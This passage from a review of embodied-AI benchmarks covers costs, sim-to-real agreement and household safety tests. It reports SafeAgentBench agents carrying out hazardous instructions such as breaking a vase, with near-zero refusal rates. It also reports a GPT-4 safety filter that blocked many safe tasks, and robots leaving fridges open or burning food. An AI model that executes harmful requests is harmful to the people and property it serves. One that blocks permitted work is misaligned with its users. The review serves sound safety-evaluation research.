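On LHPR-VLN, extra steps can achieve only a limited amount because the benchmark moves on to the next goal each time the agent stops, even if it stopped in the wrong place. With the larger step budget, Astra reached 63% of individual goals but reached every goal in only 29% of episodes.

The navigation gains don't come only from extra steps. Since a wrong stop can end a navigation episode, the researchers seem to have rerun failed episodes with the larger budget while keeping the earlier successes, which gave Astra a second attempt. Of the 25 successes it gained across the three navigation benchmarks, 12 came within the official number of steps, so a second attempt alone might have produced nearly half of the gain.

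### Tokens, hours and a world that waits

The table gives average use per test episode, including failures. It leaves out the one-time preparation for each task, which took about half an hour for DexJoCo and Bench2Dex. Some token counts are incomplete, so the true figures may be higher.

| Benchmark | Tokens, official limit | Tokens, up to 10 times | Time, official limit | Time, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
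| LIBERO-Long++ | 1.0 million | 1.1 million | 53 min | 54 min |
| DexJoCo | 7.5 million | 10.6 million | 18 min | 28 min |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | 8.9 million | 9.4 million | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Bench2Dex | 11.2 million | 33.7 million | 30 min | 1 h 35 min |
| RoboDojo | 12.5 million | 38.6 million | 55 min | 3 h 37 min |

The researchers estimate that a million tokens cost about one dollar, because most of them are repeated input, which the provider charges less for. At that rate, a RoboDojo episode would cost about $12 at the official step limit and $39 with the extended budget. Raising the step limit tenfold rarely raises the cost tenfold, since most episodes end early. Episodes are expensive when Astra keeps trying and still fails, as in the laptop task, which costs about $138 per episode.

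In a separate RoboDojo test without demonstrations, replacing older exchanges in the conversation history with a summary cut token use by two-thirds. The success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.1%, but with 126 episodes that rise could be due to chance.

The times in the table are mostly thinking time, which doesn't count towards the step limit. RoboDojo's official limits range from 200 to 1,900 control steps, and the robot carries out 25 steps per second:

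$$\frac{200}{25} = 8 \text{ seconds}, \qquad \frac{1900}{25} = 76 \text{ seconds}$$

The robot therefore moves for at most 8 to 76 seconds, depending on the task, while Astra computes for an average of 55 minutes, 43 times the longest movement limit. With the extended budget, the movement limits rise to between 80 seconds and nearly 13 minutes, and Astra's average computing time rises to more than three and a half hours.

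Astra's computation time doesn't affect its score, because the simulator pauses while it computes. One RoboDojo task requires the robot to pick a matching object from a conveyor belt. Astra succeeded in all five episodes, averaging 11 minutes of computation per episode, but the belt stood still during that time. A real belt would have carried the object out of reach before Astra finished computing.

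Gao and colleagues point out in their survey of physical AI that the robot and its surroundings keep changing during computation, so a target that was correct when the robot took a picture may be wrong by the time it moves. A cup on a table will usually still be there a minute later, but an egg in a hot pan will have changed. None of the 12 benchmarks was run both with and without pausing the world during computation, so the study doesn't measure how many points the pause adds. The study's household prototype does run without the pause.

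### Does a trained policy reduce the need for extra steps?

A trained policy produces movements much faster than Astra does, so combining the two might achieve more within the official limit. The study tested several combinations on RoboDojo with a version of π0.5 trained on the benchmark's tasks.

| Set-up | Success rate | Astra's tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
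| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Astra checks every movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 million |
| Astra checks four proposed movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra with demonstrations, no π0.5 | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Astra with demonstrations, checking π0.5's proposals | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

These rates give RoboDojo's five task groups equal weight, so Astra with demonstrations scores 29.7% here but 27.6% in the earlier table. The study also reports two token counts for that set-up, 9.6 million here and 12.5 million in its full results.

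Passing subgoals to the π0.5 policy worked no better than using π0.5 alone. The policy helped only when Astra could reject or change its movements. Checking four movements at a time worked at least as well as checking each one and used far fewer tokens.

Without extra steps, the best combination nearly doubled the success rate of Astra with demonstrations. But it still fell well short of the 81.9% that Astra reached with the extended budget, and it depends on demonstrations both for Astra's notes and for training π0.5. A related system that the researchers submitted to the public leaderboard scored 49.2%.

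### Does success in simulation predict success on a real robot?

Researchers were already comparing simulated and real results before general models could control robots. In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, which is unrelated to SIMPLE, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built simulated versions of real test scenes, matched the images and robot control to the originals, and checked whether policies that did well in simulation also did well in the real scenes.

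SIMPLER uses two measures. The first is the linear correlation between simulated and real success rates. The second, mean maximum rank violation, measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. If policy $i$ has a real success rate $R_i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes its worst misordering, measured by the real gap between the two policies. Lower is better.

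Suppose researchers test three policies on a real robot and in two simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Simulator Y wrongly ranks B above A. Their real success rates differ by 0.10, so A and B each receive a penalty of 0.10 and C receives none. The average penalty is $(0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.067$. The correlation is still high, at 0.93. If Y had swapped A and C instead, the penalty would have been much larger because their real success rates differ by 0.40.

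Simulator X has a perfect score on both of SIMPLER's measures, even though every policy succeeds twice as often on the real robot as in X. The measures therefore show whether a simulator is good for choosing between policies, but not whether a policy with a 30% success rate in simulation will have the same rate in a real kitchen.

### Sixteen tasks built twice

In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model succeeds and fails at the same tasks in simulation and on real robots. They set up 16 household tasks for two real robot arms and rebuilt each task in Isaac Sim. They measured and weighed the objects, then adjusted friction and softness until the simulated objects slid and deformed like the real ones. GPT-6 Astra attempted each version of each task three times, without demonstrations.

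The tasks have three levels of physical difficulty. At the first, the robot must grasp an object in a suitable place and position it, as in nesting one cup in another. The second also requires controlled force, as in pulling a drawer or lifting jelly without damaging it. At the third, the robot must repeatedly let go and take hold again, as in unscrewing a bottle cap.

| Level | Tasks | Simulated successes | Real successes |
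|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping and positioning | 5 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Controlled force | 7 | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Controlled force with changing contact | 4 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 16 | 20 of 48 | 22 of 48 |

Ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both versions, and the other six differed by one. The correlation across tasks is about 0.91. The failures were often similar too. In both versions, for example, Astra could pick up a hat but couldn't line up the hat's opening with a branch of the hat rack.

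The agreement is encouraging, but Astra never completed seven of the ten matching tasks. A simulator can match a score of zero simply by being difficult, so those tasks provide little evidence about whether it would detect an improvement. The scoring also differed slightly. In a task to line up a charger with a socket, people judged the real attempts from video, while the simulator applied a fixed tolerance. Astra succeeded three times on the real robot and twice in simulation, where the third attempt ran out of model calls while Astra was still adjusting the charger.

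Yu and colleagues caution that their result applies only to Astra. They also tuned their simulator carefully to one set of objects, so the result doesn't show that scores on RoboDojo or BEHAVIOR would transfer to a real robot. The October study concludes that simulation has so far predicted real results for short tabletop tasks but not for long household activities.

### Eight real robots

The real-robot trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covered three single arms, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair with multi-fingered hands, two wheeled robots and a humanoid. Astra received no demonstrations, but people gave it information such as joint limits and safety rules and, on some robots, advice on where to grasp. Many trials had a one-hour limit instead of a step limit. A person judged each result.

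The last column below gives the range of true success rates that would be reasonably consistent with each count, using a 95% confidence interval.

| Kind of task | Successes | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 73% to nearly 100% |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 | 0% to 28% |
| Navigation and search, on one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 | 20% to 61% |
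| Picking up and dropping a toy, on the humanoid | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

These samples show that simple pick-and-place is easier for Astra than inserting a plug, since the first two ranges don't overlap. But they are far too small to show whether Astra is reliable enough for everyday use, because even 17 successes in 18 attempts could come from a robot that fails a quarter of the time. The humanoid result shows only that the task is possible.

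The ranges also assume that every trial is an independent test of the same ability, but the trials involve different robots and objects. The scores also depend on which trials are counted. The pick-and-place count has only one failure, so it can't include the attempts to grasp a bottle with a multi-fingered hand, two of which failed. The pair of arms with grippers succeeded in all 14 reported trials, but the researchers describe these as demonstrations of what Astra can do and don't say how many other attempts they made.

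Cloth-folding results are even harder to summarise because the judges had no common standard for a good fold. Astra succeeded in two of four attempts on one arm and all three on another.

The navigation result comes from a deliberately basic set-up. The robot had one camera, no map and no collision detection, and it estimated its position from its own commands. It sometimes forgot that it had reached the goal area, and it almost never recovered after a collision. The result is therefore weak evidence about how Astra would navigate with better equipment.

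Astra could sometimes compensate for a poor view. With one arm, it failed to put a flower in a vase because the opening was outside the wrist camera's view. With two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower.

More time helps less on real hardware than in simulation. Astra spent about 90% of each humanoid run thinking, and the two successful attempts to pick up the toy each took over an hour. Long runs also strain the equipment. Both attempts to collect flowers with one of the wheeled robots ended when its torso overheated, and a robot hand reached 62°C during repeated grasps.

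The difference between the two settings is clearest with plugs. In RoboDojo, with ten demonstrations and up to ten times the official steps, Astra plugged in a charger in all five episodes. On real robots, without demonstrations, it failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. The robots and plugs also differed, so we can't tell from these trials which condition mattered most. Part of the difference comes from collision faults, which stopped the robot and ended two of the three attempts on one arm. A simulated arm can usually bump into a socket and try again.

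## Which abilities do the existing suites leave untested?

A good household robot turns off the stove after cooking and closes the fridge without being asked. Most of the suites described so far can't detect whether an agent does either, because they check only a fixed list of conditions.

### When burnt bacon counts as cooked

BEHAVIOR-1K's cook_bacon activity starts with six rashers on a tray in the fridge and a frying pan on the stove. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reprints the complete goal, which is that every rasher is cooked and the fridge is open. The simulator tests the goal at every step, and the episode succeeds the first time both conditions hold.

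The fridge condition may be a misprint for "not open". As printed, it requires a robot that closes the fridge after taking out the bacon to reopen it before it can succeed.

Neither condition involves the stove, so the robot can succeed while leaving it on. It can also succeed with burnt bacon. The cooking rule described earlier for iGibson 2.0 and OmniGibson has an upper temperature limit, above which food no longer counts as cooked, but according to the study, cook_bacon checks only the lower limit. If the robot fries the rashers one after another and leaves them all in the pan, the first can burn before the last is done without failing the episode. The episode ends on success, so the score can't reflect what happens if the robot then walks away from a lit burner.

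A check of only the final state can miss harm that the agent's later actions have hidden. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate. The final state looks fine, but the apple has touched the stains.

Some checks don't match the instruction. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives an example from Bench2Dex, the benchmark for multi-fingered hands, in which the agent has to pack three condiments in a box. An agent that packs the soy sauce and vinegar on their sides follows the instruction but fails the check, which requires those two bottles to be upright.

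The goal formulas in UniETP, the planning benchmark by Xu and colleagues, can include "before" and "until", and the software evaluates them on a record of the whole episode. That record advances by action rather than by clock time, so a formula can require the agent to close the fridge before it does something else, but can't require it to close the fridge within a minute.

### A request with deadlines and partial answers

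The October study sets cook_bacon beside a specification of its own for the request "make breakfast". The numbers in it are only illustrations.

| | cook_bacon | "Make breakfast" |
|---|---|---|
| What earns credit | Every rasher cooked and the fridge open | Toast earns 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, egg, toast and coffee 1.0 |
| Effect of time | None | Full value within 15 minutes, when the resident leaves, falling to zero at 30 |
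| Burnt food | Counts as cooked | Doesn't count as served |
| Fridge door | Open at the end | Closed within a minute of each opening |
| Burner | No condition | Off within two minutes if nothing is on it |
| Water on the floor | No condition | Gone within five minutes |
| Forbidden throughout | Nothing | Fire, or the robot touching a person |
| When judging stops | The first time the goal holds | Five minutes after the agent says it has finished |

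If breakfast arrives after $t$ minutes, its value is multiplied by

$$v(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & t \le 15 \\ (30 - t)/15 & 15 < t < 30 \\ 0 & t \ge 30 \end{cases}$$

The study doesn't specify that the two parts are multiplied, but this is the simplest way to combine them. Egg and toast after 10 minutes would then score 0.8, a full breakfast after 21 minutes would score 0.6, and a full breakfast after an hour would score 0. An agent that spends too long planning a full breakfast would therefore score lower than one that quickly makes egg and toast.

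The clock runs while the agent thinks. The agent also never sees the judge's definitions of "cooked" (at least 70°C in the middle) and "burnt" (at least 200°C on the surface), so it has to assess the food by looking at it.

### Five failures in one apartment

No complete benchmark of this kind exists yet, but the researchers built a prototype in Isaac Sim, a one-bedroom apartment with working taps, appliances and a stove that heats food. GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed AgiBot G2 robot there. The model received a description of the robot but no demonstrations, and it saw the apartment only through the robot's cameras. The study describes five failures.

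| Task | What happened | Would a check of the final state notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a desk | While moving a book, the robot knocked other things to the floor and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow | Not if the goal covers only the book |
| Putting groceries away | It opened the fridge for the milk, then started carrying fruit to the table. The door stayed open from 300 to 765 seconds | No, because the door was closed by the end |
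| Making breakfast | It held the fridge door open with one arm, but the door blocked its other arm from the bacon. When it let go to reach in, the door swung shut | Yes, if the goal requires cooked bacon |
| Closing an unfamiliar tap | It kept pushing the handle instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed | Only if the goal mentions the tap or the floor |
| Frying an egg | It decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred | Not under a rule like cook_bacon's |

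The breakfast specification would catch the open fridge, since the door was open for nearly eight minutes and the limit is one. Its burner rule applies only to an empty burner, so it wouldn't catch the egg. The egg would fail because burnt food doesn't count as served.

The study presents the egg as a case of acting on outdated observations, with Astra reasoning as though the scene would not change in the meantime. That is plausible, but the decision shown took only 8 of the 90 seconds. The study doesn't report how much of the remaining time went to further decisions and how much to moving the arm, so a faster model might not have saved the egg.

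These few runs were chosen to illustrate problems. The study gives no success rates and no comparison with another agent or a person, so the runs can't establish how often Astra leaves a fridge open. They do show that a model with high scores on several benchmarks can make mistakes that those benchmarks would not record.

### Hazards that the agent creates

IS-Bench tests some of these unstated duties directly. Lu and colleagues added hazards to household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, producing 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks. Each safety condition is tied to a risky action. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before the action. For example, the agent should remove a bottle of oil from the stove before lighting a burner. The rest must be met afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

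The agent chooses from 18 high-level commands. Lu and colleagues measured how many tasks it completed and how many it completed without breaking any safety condition. They tested three prompts. The first contained only a general reminder to consider hazards, the second instructed the model to list the risks before planning, and the third included the exact safety conditions. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

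| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Given the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o broke at least one safety condition in more than half of the tasks it completed. An ordinary success rate would have counted all of these tasks as successes. When told the conditions, it completed twice as many tasks safely, so it had more trouble noticing hazards than dealing with them.

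With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky action but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. For example, it usually turned off the stove after using it but rarely cleared the area around it beforehand. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out what it must do afterward from the text record of its own actions, whereas precautions depend more on looking carefully at the scene.

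The percentages for these three models all correspond to whole numbers out of 80, so each model probably attempted about half of the scenarios. The standard error would then be about five points, which is too large to rank the models, but the gap between how often they complete a task and how often they complete it safely would still be too large to come from sampling error.

Only the agent changes anything in *IS-Bench*, and no people live in its houses. Its conditions also have no deadlines in seconds. *IS-Bench* can therefore test whether an agent turns off the stove, but not whether it does so before the food burns.

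Other suites define safety similarly. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) introduces SafePlan-Bench, which requires both every action and the final state to be safe.

### Refusing a dangerous request

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents will carry out dangerous instructions. It has 750 tasks set in AI2-THOR, of which 450 are hazardous and 300 are safe tasks of similar length for comparison.

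Nine agent designs used GPT-4, a model from 2023, as their planner. Given 300 detailed hazardous instructions, such as breaking a vase, the most cautious design refused 10%, and six designs had refusal rates that rounded to 0%. Swapping GPT-4 for other models, including the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, made little difference to refusal rates.

The wording of the instruction mattered more. The most cautious design, ReAct, generates reasoning in text before each action. It refused 19% of concrete instructions, such as putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on, but 48% of the most abstract ones, such as causing harm to property. It seems to have detected danger more easily when the instruction named the harm than when the harm had to be inferred.

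An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. To separate the two, Yin and colleagues let $\theta$ be the agent's success rate on the safe tasks it accepts and $\alpha$ the chance that it detects the danger in a hazardous task it has accepted. They assume that these are independent and that both sets of tasks are equally hard, which gives

$$P(\text{success on an accepted hazardous task}) = \theta(1 - \alpha)$$

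Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of the safe tasks and 56% of the hazardous ones. Then $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the agent deliberately fails 14% of the hazardous tasks. It fails another 30% because it plans badly. In all nine designs, bad planning prevented more harm than refusals and deliberate failures did, so a better planner with the same caution would be more dangerous.

SafeAgentBench also has 50 longer tasks with a safety requirement, such as turning off a burner within two steps of turning it on. The burner task sets a deadline, but in steps rather than seconds. The best agent design, which has a memory module, completed 70% of the 50 tasks safely. The agent receives the safety requirement along with the task, so these tasks don't test whether it would notice a requirement that nobody stated.

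As a simple defence, Yin and colleagues added a GPT-4 filter that inspected each planned step and stopped the agent if the step seemed unsafe. The filter blocked some hazardous actions but also many safe tasks, and it barely helped with longer tasks. A safety benchmark without safe tasks for comparison would not have shown that the filter blocked them, and it would give a perfect score to a robot that refuses everything.

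### Spotting hazards without doing a chore

Two benchmarks with almost the same name test a narrower skill. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), an agent walks through a simulated home, adjusts its view and reports the hazards it sees. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, checked by people, covering five categories of hazard. The agent has to find a good viewpoint, which a test with fixed images can't measure. But its only job is to look for hazards, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot carrying fruit would notice an open fridge without being prompted.

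*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) asks vision-language models to detect unsafe robot actions in videos. Its makers drew possible dangers from a language model and from injury reports covering about 100 US hospitals, then made the videos with physical simulation and video generation. The model never acts, so the benchmark is closer to a test for a safety monitor than for the robot itself.

The October study cites RoboHarm, a test published in September 2026 of whether leading robot policies refuse unsafe instructions, but none of the twelve benchmarks the study ran Astra on was a safety suite. The IS-Bench and SafeAgentBench scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would make a safety mistake such as leaving the stove on.

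### Sharing the work with a person

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) has 100,000 tasks in which a robot shares chores with a person in 60 simulated houses. Some tasks specify an order, such as clearing the candles from the table before bringing the plates. Others include steps that the robot can't do and has to leave to its partner, such as washing dishes.

PARTNR checks the full sequence of states during an episode, so it can confirm that the cups someone filled in the kitchen are the same ones that reached the dining table.

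In the automated tests, two agents, each run by Llama 3.1 70B, completed 73% of tasks when they had ready-made skills and perfect information about the objects they had found. Replacing the ready-made skills with learned ones reduced this to 57%, and replacing the simulator's object data with camera-based perception reduced it to 30%. Chang and colleagues compare the 30% with the 93% that people achieved. But the people looked at the house themselves and used a keyboard and mouse, so they didn't depend on the robot's learned skills or its object detector. The 73% is probably a fairer comparison for planning, and it is still 20 percentage points below the human result.

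Two independently controlled agents also got in each other's way, taking 3,295 simulation steps on average, compared with 2,519 for one agent working alone. They repeated each other's work and moved objects unrelated to the task.

Chang and colleagues then recruited 129 people, some of whom worked with a robot controlled by a language model.

| Who did the task | Success rate | Simulation steps | Robot's share of the work |
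|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people, one of them controlling the robot | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| A person and a smaller model trained on similar tasks | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

The success rates are nearly identical because people adapt to the robot's mistakes, but adapting takes extra steps. A human partner reduced the number of steps by 22%, while the smaller model increased it by 13% and the larger one by 40%. A benchmark that reported only the team's success rate would not have shown that the robot was a hindrance.

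The smaller model has 8 billion parameters and answers 8.6 times as fast as the larger one. Chang and colleagues think this speed helped it work with real people. If so, PARTNR's human trials already penalise slow thinking to some extent. These models are from 2024, though, and a current model might be a much better partner.

The robot in PARTNR has eight commands, including one for waiting but none for speaking. For example, it can leave the dishes for its partner but can't ask whether the partner will wash them.

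### Which abilities have a test?

The table below sorts abilities by which kind of suite tests them. "General" means that a suite for ordinary task performance tests the ability, and "specialised" means that only suites built around that ability or a closely related one do. "None found" does not rule out a test, because new robot benchmarks appear constantly and one of them may cover the ability.

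The October study also mentions three older specialised suites. Housekeep and TIDEE test whether an agent can tidy a home without being told where things go. HAZARD tests whether an agent can rescue objects while a disaster spreads.

| Ability | Mark | Closest tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering across tasks | General | GOAT-Bench, for places seen in earlier searches | What the agent learned during an earlier chore |
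| Simple exchanges with people | General | EmbodiedEval, for handing over objects and following gestures | A person busy with their own work |
| Sharing chores with people | Specialised | PARTNR | Conversation between the partners |
| Acting while the world changes | Specialised | HAZARD | Ordinary chores, such as cooking |
| Duties no one states | Specialised | IS-Bench; Housekeep and TIDEE | Deadlines in seconds |
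| Refusing dangerous requests | Specialised | SafeAgentBench, RoboHarm | Requests that become dangerous later |
| Touch and force | Specialised | Bench2Dex | Chores that need touch in a whole home |
| Avoiding side effects | Specialised | IS-Bench, for hazards; PARTNR, for needless actions | Objects the robot knocks over or shifts |
| Learning an unfamiliar appliance | None found | The household prototype, EmbodiedLab | How quickly the agent learns |
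| Knowing when to ask for help | None found | PARTNR's tasks that need the partner | Whether the agent asks, and when |

Some of these marks are borderline. GOAT-Bench is marked "general" for memory because an agent can return to an oven it passed while searching for a chair, but this doesn't require remembering how the oven works. The October study proposes scoring an agent's whole stay in one home instead of a single task, so that what it learns from one request can help with the next.

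Simulators that provide touch outnumber benchmarks that require it. Bench2Dex combines vision and touch for pairs of multi-fingered hands. Astra did much better on touch-dependent tasks when it received force readings, so suites that supply only images can miss a large part of what a robot could do.

The usual interface doesn't test whether an agent can work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance, because it provides a single command for actions such as switching on the microwave. A real air fryer may have only a wind-up timer, and a toaster's dial has a range of settings. EmbodiedLab comes closer, since its agents have to operate scientific apparatus, but its milestones track the progress of the experiment, not how fast the agent learns to use a device.

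Whether a robot should ask for help also depends on its body. In the October study's example, a humanoid might fetch a step stool to reach a ceiling bulb, whereas a robot on wheels should ask someone. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* includes benchmarks in which agents act on a dialogue, which is a useful skill but an easier one than recognising that a dialogue is needed.

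### Would wider tests be reliable and affordable?

Judging whether an open-ended request was fulfilled is harder than checking a list. The October study cites tests in which vision-language models judged whether a robot had completed an assembly task involving close contact between parts. Their balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, was at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a model that judges the agent.

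Yin and colleagues had better results with GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed with people 90% to 92% of the time in a study with 1,008 human ratings. But it was comparing written plans with the instruction, which is much easier than telling from a video whether a peg is fully in its hole. A more convincing reply is that many duties don't need a learned judge, because the simulator already stores facts like the angle of the fridge door and the temperature of the egg. A learned judge is necessary only for questions like whether a desk looks tidy, and researchers can test it against people's rankings of the same outcomes.

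This reply depends on the simulator being right. If it models a joint wrongly, an agent can appear to succeed, and if it handles contact badly, a good grasp can appear to fail. The prototype's failures with the tap and the fridge door could therefore be simulator errors. Yin and colleagues had similar trouble with AI2-THOR, which has unstable physics that can spoil a correct plan and no "wet" state to show that the agent has poured water, so they also used GPT-4 to judge the plans. On detailed hazardous tasks, the two methods' success rates differed by up to 22 points, and neither was consistently higher, so the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of agent.

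This weakness is a reason to repeat some tasks on real robots, as Yu and colleagues did, especially the long household tasks that their comparison didn't cover. It isn't a reason to prefer existing suites, since they share it.

A stronger objection is the computing time required. If the world keeps running while the agent thinks, the simulator has to compute all dripping and heating during that time. At the speed measured for OmniGibson with all its physics switched on, an hour in a small house would take two and a half hours to simulate. Researchers would need many such runs to compare agents reliably.

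Writing the tests also takes a lot of work. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* argues that automation mostly shifts the work from writing tasks to checking and maintaining them. For PARTNR, for example, Chang and colleagues had to discard or edit about 90% of the instructions that a language model first wrote freely. Only half of the automatically written success checks were correct at first, compared with 92% after the model was given a verified example to adapt.

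Much of the missing coverage, however, doesn't require real-time simulation. IS-Bench tests unstated duties in an existing simulator that pauses for the agent, and any benchmark that records its episodes could count the objects a robot knocks over. Only abilities that depend on timing, such as rescuing an egg, need the more demanding real-time set-up.

A running clock also makes scores depend on hardware. The same model could burn the egg on a busy afternoon, when the provider's servers are slow, and save it at night. Pausing the world while the model responds avoids this, but then the score no longer reflects speed. Some researchers instead advance the world by a fixed amount for each token the model generates, which makes results repeatable but doesn't reflect the delays of a real system.

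The October study allows scores to depend on hardware, because a person waiting for breakfast experiences the delay whatever its cause. It proposes counting the time the model spends reasoning, using tools and communicating with the robot, but not the time the computer needs to run the simulation. A benchmark could also report two scores, one using a fixed time per token to compare models and one using real time to test whether a particular system is fast enough for a task such as frying an egg.
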